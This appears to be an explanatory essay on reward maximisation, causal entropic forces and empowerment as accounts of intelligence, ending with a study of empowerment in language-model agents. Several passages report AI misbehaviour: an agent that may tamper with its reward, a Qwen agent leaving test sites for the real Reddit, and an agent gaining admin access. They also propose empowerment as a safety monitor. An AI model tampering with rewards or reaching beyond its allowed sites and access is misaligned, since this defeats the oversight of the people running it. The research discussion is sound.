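AlphaZero nevertheless learned to handle openings, endgames, piece mobility and king safety, and it found new opening sequences in Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero was still the stronger player, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine and at judging them. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that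 one architecture could master chess, shogi and Go, since the strongest chess and shogi programs had relied on methods specific to each game.

However, DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so the one that played chess could not play Go. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel raised this limitation and asked whether reinforcement learning can teach only one thing at a time. Sutton replied that DeepMind had not been trying to build one agent for every game, and that a person lives in a single world in which chess and Atari games are just different situations. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it means that AlphaZero did not test the theory's main claim, which is about a single rich world.

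AlphaZero also had an exact model of its world, because the rules determine the result of every move. A squirrel has no exact model of winter and cannot rehearse millions of winters. Silver and colleagues agree that their examples are far narrower than natural environments. AlphaZero shows that a win-or-lose signal can produce skills that nobody specified, but Go doesn't require a player to understand language or persuade anyone.

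### Goals that a reward cannot express

The first step of the argument needs only a wide variety of goals. An older and more general claim, Sutton's reward hypothesis, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this claim for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action.

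Abel and colleagues imagine that Alice has a task in mind and sets a reward for Bob, an agent that will maximise it. Alice may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each kind of description, they prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward.

One of their examples has only two states. Suppose Bob moves back and forth between rooms A and B, and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants Bob to press different buttons in the two rooms, and doesn't mind which he presses where. A Markov reward here consists of four numbers: *a* for red in room A, *b* for blue in room A, *c* for red in room B and *d* for blue in room B.

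| Button in room A | Button in room B | Acceptable to Alice | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. So whatever numbers Alice chooses, the acceptable policies cannot each earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not change this, because it shrinks *c* and *d* by the same factor in every row.

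The problem disappears if the reward can depend on the previous button, since Alice can then reward Bob for switching. But it also arises outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. They also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know in advance which environment Bob will be in.

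### The conditions under which one reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms.

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. "I cannot compare them" is not allowed.
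- **Transitivity:** preferences do not go round in circles. Someone who prefers a train to a bus and a bus to a taxi must prefer the train to the taxi.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
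- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on what follows, and it serves as the discount for that step.

The first four axioms come from the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that a person's preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some number. One could then define the reward at each step as the change in that number, but calculating the reward might require a record of the whole history. The last axiom removes the need for that record.

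Alice's task breaks the last axiom, which allows an added first step to weaken a preference but not to reverse it. After red in room A she prefers blue in room B, and after blue in room A she prefers red. Bowling and colleagues' account is therefore consistent with Abel's result and explains it. Since real agents can have memory, this restriction is not a serious objection to the claim about intelligence.

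Violations of the other axioms are harder to repair. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A earns £100 and uses 10 units. Plan B earns £150 but uses 15, so the firm chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the taxi in its depot half the time, where it earns nothing and uses 5 units. With the coin toss, plan A averages £50 and 7.5 units, and plan B averages £75 and 10 units. Both are within the limit, so the firm now chooses B, which violates independence. No fixed charge for energy reproduces both choices, because a charge above £10 a unit favours A in both cases and a charge below £10 favours B in both.

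Limits on averages are common in business and engineering, which counts against dismissing the firm's goal as irrational. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related point about completeness: anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals with parts that cannot be compared. Some philosophers think that justice and mercy cannot be compared. The reward hypothesis is therefore true of a large and well-defined class of goals, and its supporters need a separate argument that the remaining goals are defective or unimportant.

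### The case for several rewards

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that agents pursue reward but argue that it should be a list of numbers, one for each objective. They point out that adding objectives with fixed weights can make some compromises impossible to select. Suppose one taxi design scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a third scores 4 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, the third design totals 4 and at least one of the others totals 5 or more. Yet a customer who cares most about the worse of the two scores would choose the third.

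"The lower of the two scores" is also a single number, as a defender could reply, but calculating it for a whole journey still requires separate rewards for speed and comfort, each with its own running total. Separate rewards can also express Alice's task. One could count red presses and another blue presses, and Alice could accept any policy that gets at least one of each per round. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies that do not involve chance, some list of Markov rewards captures that set.

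Separate rewards also help when priorities change. If the price of energy doubles, a taxi that has tracked time and energy separately can adjust its route at once, while one that has seen only a combined score has much less information to work with. Sutton's remarks to Patel suggest a partial answer: an agent learns from everything it senses, not only from its reward. A taxi given only a combined score could still work out the new best route if it had learned how much energy each route uses.

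Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution may favour a single outcome, reproduction, but an animal has separate drives for food, water, social contact and the avoidance of pain. Pain requires an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours. Even salt intake depends on signals from taste, digestion and the blood. This is good evidence about how animals work, but an animal must still choose one action at a time. However many drives produce its choices, a single reward describes them correctly if they satisfy the five axioms.

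The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and some use of language. They doubt it could account for the more complex social uses of language, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. They also argue that building general AI around a single reward would make unsafe behaviour more likely. This could be true even if a single reward were enough for intelligence.

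### Whether anything could prove the claim wrong

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless", and says that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and keep repeating that known solutions are consistent with it. The complaint has some force because any behaviour can be explained by choosing a suitable reward, just as a statue can be said to maximise a reward for standing still.

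Silver and colleagues anticipate this and make a stronger claim, that intelligence will arise from simple rewards not designed to produce it. This version could be false. Bacteria live in the same natural world as squirrels and face the same pressure to reproduce, but have not needed to plan or bluff. A defender could say that a bacterium's tiny body limits what it can do and learn, so its environment is not rich in the relevant sense. But nobody has specified in advance how rich the environment or how powerful the agent must be, so a defender can blame any failed experiment on a poor environment or a weak agent.

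Course slides from McGill University present "Reward is enough" more modestly, as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could serve as one overarching problem for AI research. On this reading, the paper proposes a research programme, which is better judged by Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness than by whether it is true. AlphaZero counts in its favour by that criterion.

### Where the reward comes from

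An engineer also has to choose the robot's reward, whereas evolution gave the squirrel its hunger. Silver and colleagues reply that the choice may hardly matter for producing intelligence. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new machinery and eventually found a company.

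That reply does not help the engineer, who wants a clean kitchen, not just an intelligent robot. In the paper's example, the measure of cleanliness could come from occasional human inspections, so a person still decides what counts as success. A capable agent may also find a way to tamper with its reward.

Another problem for the pebble collector is that founding a company brings no pebbles for years. Sutton's answer is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent learns to predict its future reward and treats a rise in the prediction as a success. If capturing a piece raises a chess player's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the increase reinforces the capture immediately. This works only if the predictions are reasonably good, and an agent that has never seen a company succeed has little to base them on.

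### The "Era of Experience" and language models

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI is running out of useful human data and should learn mainly from its own interactions with the world. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* lists their three eras: simulation, which included AlphaGo; human data, which began with the language model GPT-3; and experience, which began in 2024 with AlphaProof. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning with a formal proof system that can check whether each step is valid.

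The paper also proposes that agents get their rewards from measurable effects in the world instead of from people's advance judgements of their actions. A person would set a broad goal, and a lower-level function would select and combine suitable signals. For a fitness goal, these might include heart rate, sleep and steps walked. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton do not explain how to choose the signals or what to do when they conflict. If the user starts walking more but sleeping less, the right reward depends on which matters more, and further experience of walking will not determine that.

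Sutton told Patel that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and that predicting the next token, as language models do, is not a goal, because the prediction does not change the world. Unlike an agent, which learns what will happen if it acts, a language model learns what a person would say next. *Reward is enough* had already argued, more mildly, that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but does not tell it how to act.

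This claim about the definition of intelligence is open to dispute. McCarthy's definition requires an ability to achieve goals, but it does not say whose. A servant can be intelligent while pursuing only an employer's goals, and a language model can likewise help with its user's goals. Sutton's definition also excludes any pure predictor, however accurate, so someone who defines intelligence as compression will reject it.

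Patel's main reply was that imitation gives a model a useful starting point. A model trained on human text will sometimes solve a hard problem, and reinforcement learning can then reward the successes. An untrained model might never succeed and so have nothing to learn from. Patel pointed out that models trained this way had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of each step can be computed, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

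They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals, and said that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Henrich's example is a problem for the idea that each agent can learn everything important from its own reward, but less of a problem for *Reward is enough*, which treats imitation as one more ability that an agent might acquire because it increases its reward.

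Sutton has since put these ideas into practice. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he started Oak Lab in 2026 with a former student, Khurram Javed, soon after arguing that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. That argument does not apply when something else can evaluate the outputs, as the proof system does for AlphaProof.

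In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation. An agent therefore can't learn everything in advance and has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in. They object that a language model's weights do not change while people use it. When the interviewers mention Cursor, a coding company that updates some of its models using data from users, Javed accepts this as an inefficient example of continual learning, because it combines data from many people instead of teaching one person's model something specific.

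This position is more moderate than the claim that language models lack the essence of intelligence. According to the podcast's summary, Sutton thinks they represent roughly a quarter of it, and Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards. Continual learning is clearly useful, but intelligence probably does not require it. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored normally on intelligence tests.

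## Causal entropic forces and the claim that intelligence keeps futures open

The reward proposal relies on evolution or an engineer to supply the agent's goal. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a model that needs no such goal. The system moves towards whichever nearby state leaves it the widest variety of futures, and in their simulations this was enough for systems to balance a pole, use a tool and cooperate.

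### From entropy to a force

The model extends a familiar kind of force. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can crumple in many more ways than they can lie straight, and random jostling carries them towards the more numerous arrangements. Physicists call this an entropic force and write it as

F = T∇S,

where T is the temperature and ∇S, the gradient of the entropy, is how steeply entropy rises as the system moves in each direction.

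Wissner-Gross and Freer keep this equation but replace the entropy of arrangements at one moment with the entropy of whole paths. Take every path that the system might follow from its present state X during a fixed period τ, called the horizon, and let p be the probability of each path. The causal path entropy is

S_c(X, τ) = Σ p log(1/p),

which is the ordinary entropy formula applied to paths. (The paper uses an integral, because real paths vary continuously, and multiplies by a physical constant.) The causal entropic force is then

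F = T_c∇S_c.

"Causal Entropic Forces" calls T_c the causal path temperature. T_c sets the strength of the force, so doubling it doubles the force, but it isn't the temperature of anything. The surroundings have a separate, ordinary temperature, which determines the size of the random kicks that make the future uncertain.

A program can estimate the force by simulating many random futures from the present state, each beginning with a random kick. The force is a weighted average of these first kicks, with more weight on those that lead to more diverse paths. If kicks to the right tend to lead to more varied futures than kicks to the left, the force pushes the system to the right.

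The force vanishes if the horizon is zero or if the surroundings are the same in every position. It also vanishes if nothing is random, because a system with only one possible path has zero path entropy wherever it starts. Interesting behaviour appeared in all four simulations when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's other forces and the horizon was longer than the system's natural time scale. For the pole, that time scale is the time it would take to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

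### The four simulations

The simplest system was a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed it to the centre and held it there. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the centre is the farthest point from the walls, so random motion from there can follow the greatest variety of paths. If the particle only diffused, its average position would drift towards the centre, but its most likely position would remain where it started.

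In the second simulation, a pole hung from a cart and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. From the upright position, the cart can easily swing the pole to any other angle. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, so its momentum would vary less.

The third was a tool-use puzzle, based on experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disc could not fit into a tube that held a small disc, but a second small disc lay outside. The force acted only on the large disc, which knocked the loose disc into the tube. The loose disc struck the trapped disc and freed it, and the large disc could then push the freed disc around. The path entropy covered the movements of all three discs, so it rose when the trapped disc was freed.

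The last puzzle required cooperation. Two discs sat in separate compartments, each with a handle at one end of the same string. The string ran round a bar that held a third disc out of reach. Pushing both handles down together pulled the bar much harder than pushing one, and the two discs started in uneven positions, so they had to coordinate their timing. An independent causal entropic force acted on each of the two discs. They lined up, pushed the handles down together and brought the third disc within reach.

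Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that only a synchronised push would work well, and both puzzles contain little besides the parts needed to solve them. A crow with a stick has to ignore many other things it could do with the stick. It also has to learn what sticks do, whereas the force is calculated from futures that follow the correct physics of the simulated world. The puzzles therefore test whether a system can use a perfect world model, but not whether it could learn one.

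### The paper, the publicity and the critics

The paper reports that the two puzzle results are, to its authors' knowledge, the first successes on standard animal cognition tests "using only a simple physical process". It suggests that causal entropic forces might underlie a general and "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour, and briefly proposes uses in economics and cosmology. It gives no evidence that the force acts on any real particle or animal.

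Publicity for the work went further. Hewitt (2013), in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, wrote on the news site Phys.org that systems which show intelligence uniformly maximise the entropy of their whole future path. Wissner-Gross also made a video for a start-up called Entropica. According to Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, the video presented the software as a powerful new AI that could reproduce complex human behaviour and "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so".

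The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker* on 6 May 2013, in an article listed in Davis's *Writings for a general audience* as "A Grand Unified Theory of Everything". According to Ball, they objected that the physics was "made up", since real particles do not behave this way. Davis thought the paper hardly belonged in a physics journal. He told Ball that physicists may like a short equation that produces something resembling intelligence, but psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care very little about parsimony.

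The science writer Philip Ball had defended the paper before watching the video. He still thought that physicists learn a lot by asking how a system would behave under an invented law, and that this one was related to respectable hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that systems far from equilibrium produce entropy as fast as possible. But he found the video "rather over the top". It did not make clear, for example, whether Entropica had made money in a real market or only in a simple simulation.

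Ball calls the paper itself modest, which is a little generous given that it proposes a potentially universal model. His defence also answers only part of the complaint. An invented law can show what would happen if particles obeyed it, but explaining animal intelligence requires a reason why animals would obey it. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) makes the same distinction, calling the models descriptive rather than explanatory. Ball had noted in an earlier article that the researchers simply imposed the force on the particles.

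Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that natural selection might favour agents that keep more futures open, because they would adapt better to change, and that an agent could estimate the causal entropic force by sampling imagined futures from a learned model of its world. This is plausible, but it makes the force a description of what a brain calculates, which would involve no new physics. The hard part would be explaining how the brain learns the model.

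A separate complaint concerned priority. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, Canessa (2013) argues that the paper's main equations closely resemble those in his own 2004 article on particles that form an elastic body. In both papers, the force is a temperature multiplied by the slope of an entropy, and both derive forces weighted by p log p. In Canessa's equations, however, p is the probability of a possible state of the system. Wissner-Gross and Freer instead use the probability of a path over a future horizon, which introduces the idea of looking ahead.

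### Kappen's objection

The most serious criticism is mathematical. Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the causal entropic force in these simulations should be exactly zero.

Suppose that at each time step the system receives a random kick drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The entropy of one kick is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits, where σ² is the variance, a measure of the typical size of the kicks. With a variance of 1, this is about 2.05 bits. Kappen shows that the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies added at each step, averaged over the places the system might have reached by then. If the variance is 1 everywhere, each step adds the same entropy wherever the system is, so ten steps give about 20.5 bits.

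The total is 20.5 bits whether the particle starts in the centre of the box or beside a wall, and whether the pole is upright or hanging. Gravity affects where the pole goes, but it does not change how uncertain the next kick is. Because the total is the same everywhere, it has no slope, and the force is zero.

The averaging procedure gives the same result. Every path that begins with a kick to the left has an equally probable counterpart that begins with an equal kick to the right and continues with the same later kicks, so their contributions cancel.

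Kappen identifies three ways to avoid this conclusion. The first is absorbing walls, which end any path that touches them. For example, a walker on a row of five squares tosses a coin to choose the direction of each step, and falls off if a step goes past either end. Of the 16 possible sequences of four steps, the walker survives 12 when starting in the middle but only 6 when starting on an end square. A rule that favours more surviving paths would send the walker to the middle. If the ends bounced the walker back instead, and the record of the path included the bounces, all 16 sequences would remain possible from every square and the rule would not favour any square.

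In all four simulations the walls are elastic, so objects bounce off them. These bounces don't reduce the variety of paths as long as the description of the system includes momentum, as Wissner-Gross and Freer's does. For example, a particle 1 cm from a wall could end up 2 cm from it by moving 1 cm away from the wall, or by moving 3 cm in the same time and bouncing off the wall on the way. It would arrive at a different speed in each case, so the two paths remain distinct.

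The second exception arises when the description leaves out part of the system. If it included only positions, the two journeys in this example would merge and the path entropy would be lower near the wall. Kappen accepts that hidden variables may explain the tool-use and cooperation results, but says they cannot explain the particle in a box or the balanced pole. "Causal Entropic Forces" does not mention that its results require hidden variables.

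The third exception arises if time is continuous. The path entropy then changes without limit as time is divided more finely. For example, a 10-second process with a path entropy of 20.5 bits at one-second steps has about −1,275 bits at steps of a hundredth of a second. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities because it is measured relative to a chosen unit.) Kappen suggests using relative entropy instead, which compares the probability of each path with its probability under some reference dynamics. Relative entropy amounts to the average control effort used to steer the system away from the reference behaviour. It can vary from place to place, so it could produce a force. But the result depends on the reference, and Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one.

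The objection implies that the published formula, taken literally, does not explain why the simulated pole balanced. The software may have estimated something else, since a program that samples a limited number of paths has to approximate their probabilities somehow.

### Many routes or many destinations

High path entropy does not always mean that many futures are open, but the two are easy to confuse because a wide choice of routes often leads to a wide choice of destinations. Suppose a traveller tosses a coin at each of three junctions to choose a road. In one town, the roads keep branching and lead to eight different places. In another, the two roads from each junction meet again at the next one, so all eight routes end in the same square. Path entropy is 3 bits in both towns because the eight routes are equally likely. The entropy of the end state is 3 bits in the first town and 0 in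 the second. Most people would say that only a traveller in the first town has an open future.

Kappen's argument does not apply to the entropy of the end state, because that can vary from place to place even when the kicks are the same everywhere. Independent programmers have tended to use similar measures. The GitHub user dyth, who tried to reimplement Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle in a box, estimated where random walks were likely to end and moved the particle towards the most probable place. The program does not reproduce the experiment reliably, and in the published example the particle moves the wrong way. Dyth attributes this to an error in the code, so the failure is weak evidence against the original result.

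Fishberg, Wong and Huver applied the idea to mazes and checkers in *AutonomousAgents*. Before each turn in a maze, their program samples random futures for going left and going right, then picks the direction with more "acceptable" outcomes. Someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable, so the program still depends on a goal to a small extent.

### Flocks, crowds and chains

The idea has had more influence on the study of animal groups. In older computer models of flocking, each simulated bird is programmed to stay close to its neighbours, match their direction and avoid collisions. These rules produce realistic flocks but do not explain why birds would follow them. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (2019), Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner gave each agent a single rule, to maximise the number of different views it could reach within a fixed number of steps, and all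 three behaviours emerged.

In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, Turner (2023) replaced the count of views with their entropy. Each agent can turn left, turn right, or go straight on at one of three speeds. It sees the others as dark patches on a ring of sensors. Before moving, it works through every sequence of actions up to a horizon, typically six steps, assuming the others will keep going straight. It then takes whichever next action leads to the most varied mixture of views.

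With five actions and six steps, each first action can continue in 3,125 ways. Counting paths would therefore give every action the same score, as one would expect from Kappen's argument. Turner's agents can still prefer one action to another because different paths can lead to the same view. An agent that strays far from the group will see much the same thing whatever it does next, which is presumably why the agents stay together.

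When fast agents could turn only moderately, they formed dense flocks in which nearly all headed the same way. Other settings produced swirling groups more like those of fish or insects. A small amount of random error in the agents' predictions of one another made the flock more orderly. Turner's explanation is that neighbours do not actually travel in perfectly straight lines, so slightly noisy predictions were more accurate. The flocks were also about half transparent, which matches observations of some real flocks. This match is better evidence than a resemblance in shape alone, but it does not show that birds carry out the calculation.

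Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, applied the causal entropic force itself to 800 simulated discs. The discs stayed scattered when the look-ahead distance was less than one disc diameter. They formed short chains at about three diameters, a labyrinth at between five and six, and a network of cells at around ten. To calculate the force, Hornischer and colleagues approximated the probability of each path from how far the path spread out in space. This spread does depend on obstacles and neighbours, so the approximation could produce a force where Kappen's calculation gives none.

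The "intelligence" in their title is a matter of definition, because they equate an agent's cognitive competence with its ability to maximise its hypothetical moves. *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) shows how little competence such patterns require. Its agents wander at random on a grid, step only into empty squares, and stop for as long as they touch at least two others. They do not look ahead, yet they gather into long chains. A connected cluster spans the grid when agents moving by these rules fill 46% of the squares, compared with about 59% when agents are placed at random and stay put.

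Andrecut attributes the chains to an attractive entropic force. A simpler description is that the agents stick together because of the stopping rule, which prevents an agent touching two others from leaving until one of them does. Either way, a complex pattern is poor evidence that the individuals in it plan ahead.

Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, apply the principle to group decisions. Eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but nobody knows which is which. They assume that, whichever door leads to four, each agent is equally likely to end up at any of the five options. Each agent then has a four-in-five chance of choosing the door with more options. The chance that all eight choose the same door is about 17%, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin.

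In a more general version, if three agents have chosen door A and one has chosen door B, the next agent picks A with probability (3+1)/(4+2), or two-thirds. Mann and Garnett connect this rule with Weber's law, under which people and animals respond to proportions rather than absolute differences. The formula is also Laplace's rule of succession, which here describes someone who starts with no opinion and learns from other people's choices. The agents' tendency to stick together may therefore come more from ordinary inference under shared uncertainty than from any drive to keep futures open.

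Group behaviour also depends on which measure of options the agents maximise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) reports that agents which maximise their reachable views align and stay together, while agents that each maximise their own empowerment form bands moving in opposite directions.

### Intelligent or only cautious

The rule favours freedom of movement, even when that means giving up stability. Some behaviour in the original simulations looks like caution, such as a particle staying in the middle of a box, as far as it can get from the walls. But the cart swings its pole up from the stable hanging position to the least stable one, from which a small movement can send it anywhere. In the tool-use puzzle, the large disc also disturbs a safe arrangement to free the trapped one.

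But it does not favour one future over another. Suppose a hungry animal can enter a room with one exit, which leads to food, or a room with eight exits, which lead to eight empty rooms. Maximising variety would send the animal into the second room. A longer horizon might correct this, since the animal would eventually starve and then have few options. But the molecules in a dead body still move in an enormous variety of ways. Death reduces the count only if someone defines paths as ending there, much as an absorbing wall ends the path of a particle.

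*Foresight AND Hindsight* (2021), a commentary on this line of research, compares living things to a burglar who has to unlock a castle, and who is obsessed with finding the key and has no interest in multiplying choices. Hornischer and colleagues use chess to argue for keeping options open, because a checkmated player has no legal moves left and good players try to keep theirs. That is sound advice in the middle of a game, when nobody can see how it will end. But a player who sees a forced checkmate will sacrifice the queen, the most mobile piece, to get it.

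## Empowerment and maximum occupancy

Empowerment counts only the differences that an agent can make and then notice, whereas path entropy counts possible futures whether or not the system can choose among them. A leaf in a gale has high path entropy but no empowerment, because it could follow many paths but can't choose between them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* in 2005, eight years before "Causal Entropic Forces", as a guide to action that would suit any animal or robot. They argued that money, high status in a group of chimpanzees and a wide choice of moves in Othello all let an agent do more things later, and their advice was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

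### How to calculate empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing actions, and receives it by reading its own sensors some steps later. If the reading reveals which actions the agent took, the agent has control. If a hundred different actions all produce the same reading, it has none. The formula is

E = max I(A; S),

where A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading that follows, and I is the mutual information between them. "Max" means the highest value that any mixture of action sequences could give, which engineers call the capacity of the channel.

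When each action has only one possible result, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results it can tell apart. Suppose an agent on a square grid can sense its position and can step in four directions or stay put. In the open, the five actions lead to five different squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the steps run into walls and leave the agent where it was, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If every action instead teleports the agent to a uniformly random square, the entropy of its next position is as high as possible, but its empowerment is 0 because its choice of action has no effect on where it lands.

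The corner also shows why the formula needs a maximum. An agent that used all five actions equally often would stay put three-fifths of the time, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, it has to end up on each of the three squares a third of the time. Empowerment therefore measures what an agent could do, which may be very different from its actual behaviour.

Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. If a robot has one button for each of two lamps, and each press lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. Most noisy cases have no such simple solution, so researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action the same probability and measures how much each action's results differ from the average across all actions. It then raises the probability of the actions whose results differ most, and repeats these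 steps until the mutual information stops rising.

The same calculation applies to longer action sequences. In five steps on an open grid, the agent has 3,125 action sequences but can reach only 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

### Boxes, mazes and sensors

Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. A box that cannot move blocks the agent and lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, it can still reach only 61 squares, but it can also leave the box in different places. Empowerment beside the box therefore rises to 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 220 different outcomes. If the agent's sensors do not register the movable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box.

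In a maze of ten squares by ten, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the dead ends to 5.52 bits at the best-connected junctions, or from about 11 reachable squares to 46. Squares with high empowerment tended to be a short walk from everywhere else, even though the calculation covered only five steps. This will not hold in every world, since something important may lie just out of range. Klyubin and colleagues also explain how to account for a predator. A dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to stay alive.

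Empowerment can also guide the design of a body. *Empowerment* describes an experiment in which an evolutionary search chose where to place an agent's sensors on a grid with a signal source at its centre. When the agent started some way from the source, the best arrangement was a cluster of sensors that located the source in two dimensions. When it started much further away, the best arrangement was a line of sensors that gave only a heading. The search found both arrangements without being told about positions or headings.

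These results show that one formula can pick out junctions, movable objects and useful sensors without a separate rule for each. They are weaker evidence about animals. *Empowerment* hypothesises that organisms without a specific goal behave as if maximising empowerment, but acknowledges that the research so far does not establish this.

Empowerment also has a basic problem as a measure of intelligence, because it depends on the agent's body and situation, not on how well the agent chooses. For example, a chess grandmaster locked in a cell has less empowerment than a toddler in a playground.

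### The empowerment of language model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) avoids this difficulty by defining "effective empowerment", which drops the maximum and uses the actions the agent actually takes. It is the average mutual information between an action and a later state, with the near future weighted more heavily. An agent that has many options but goes round in circles therefore scores low.

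Counting outcomes does not work for a language model agent, because it reads and writes text, and the same situation can be worded in many ways. Song and colleagues instead train a neural network to distinguish the observation that actually came later from decoys taken from other runs. The network makes one estimate from the current observation alone and another from the observation and the action. If knowing the action raises the probability of a certain later web page from 1/8 to 1/2, that case contributes 2 bits. The method does not use the agent's goal or reward.

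Song and colleagues first tested the method on two text games small enough to calculate the right answers. The estimates ranked the states in nearly the right order, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions in a grid game, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits, and the new method 0.05. Without step-by-step reasoning, agents' effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in a grid game with movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

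The main test ran four language models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of realistic websites on a private server. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks required reasoning about prices and the agents could already get around the site well. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was a modest 0.39. Measures of how varied the agents' behaviour was had lower correlations, from −0.04 to 0.16.

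Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of the Qwen model on customer-service tasks. On the airline tasks, the larger models had more effective empowerment and earned more reward. On the shop tasks, where all three models failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models had more effective empowerment. They kept inventing invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages that the method counted as control. A Qwen model also scored high on empowerment in WebArena's copy of Reddit, despite doing the tasks badly, because in 40% of its runs it left for outside websites such as the real Reddit.

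The correlations are only preliminary evidence that effective empowerment tracks competence, because each comparison includes just three or four models, all well behind today's best. The failures are more informative because they all have the same cause. The measure counts any effect an agent has on what it later observes, whether or not that effect is useful.

That may be an advantage in a safety monitor. In another test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a site's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits, while invalid attempts scored −0.09. True mutual information cannot be negative, but these estimates are approximate. A monitor could therefore flag when an agent gains access to something important, even if nobody listed that kind of access in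 advance.

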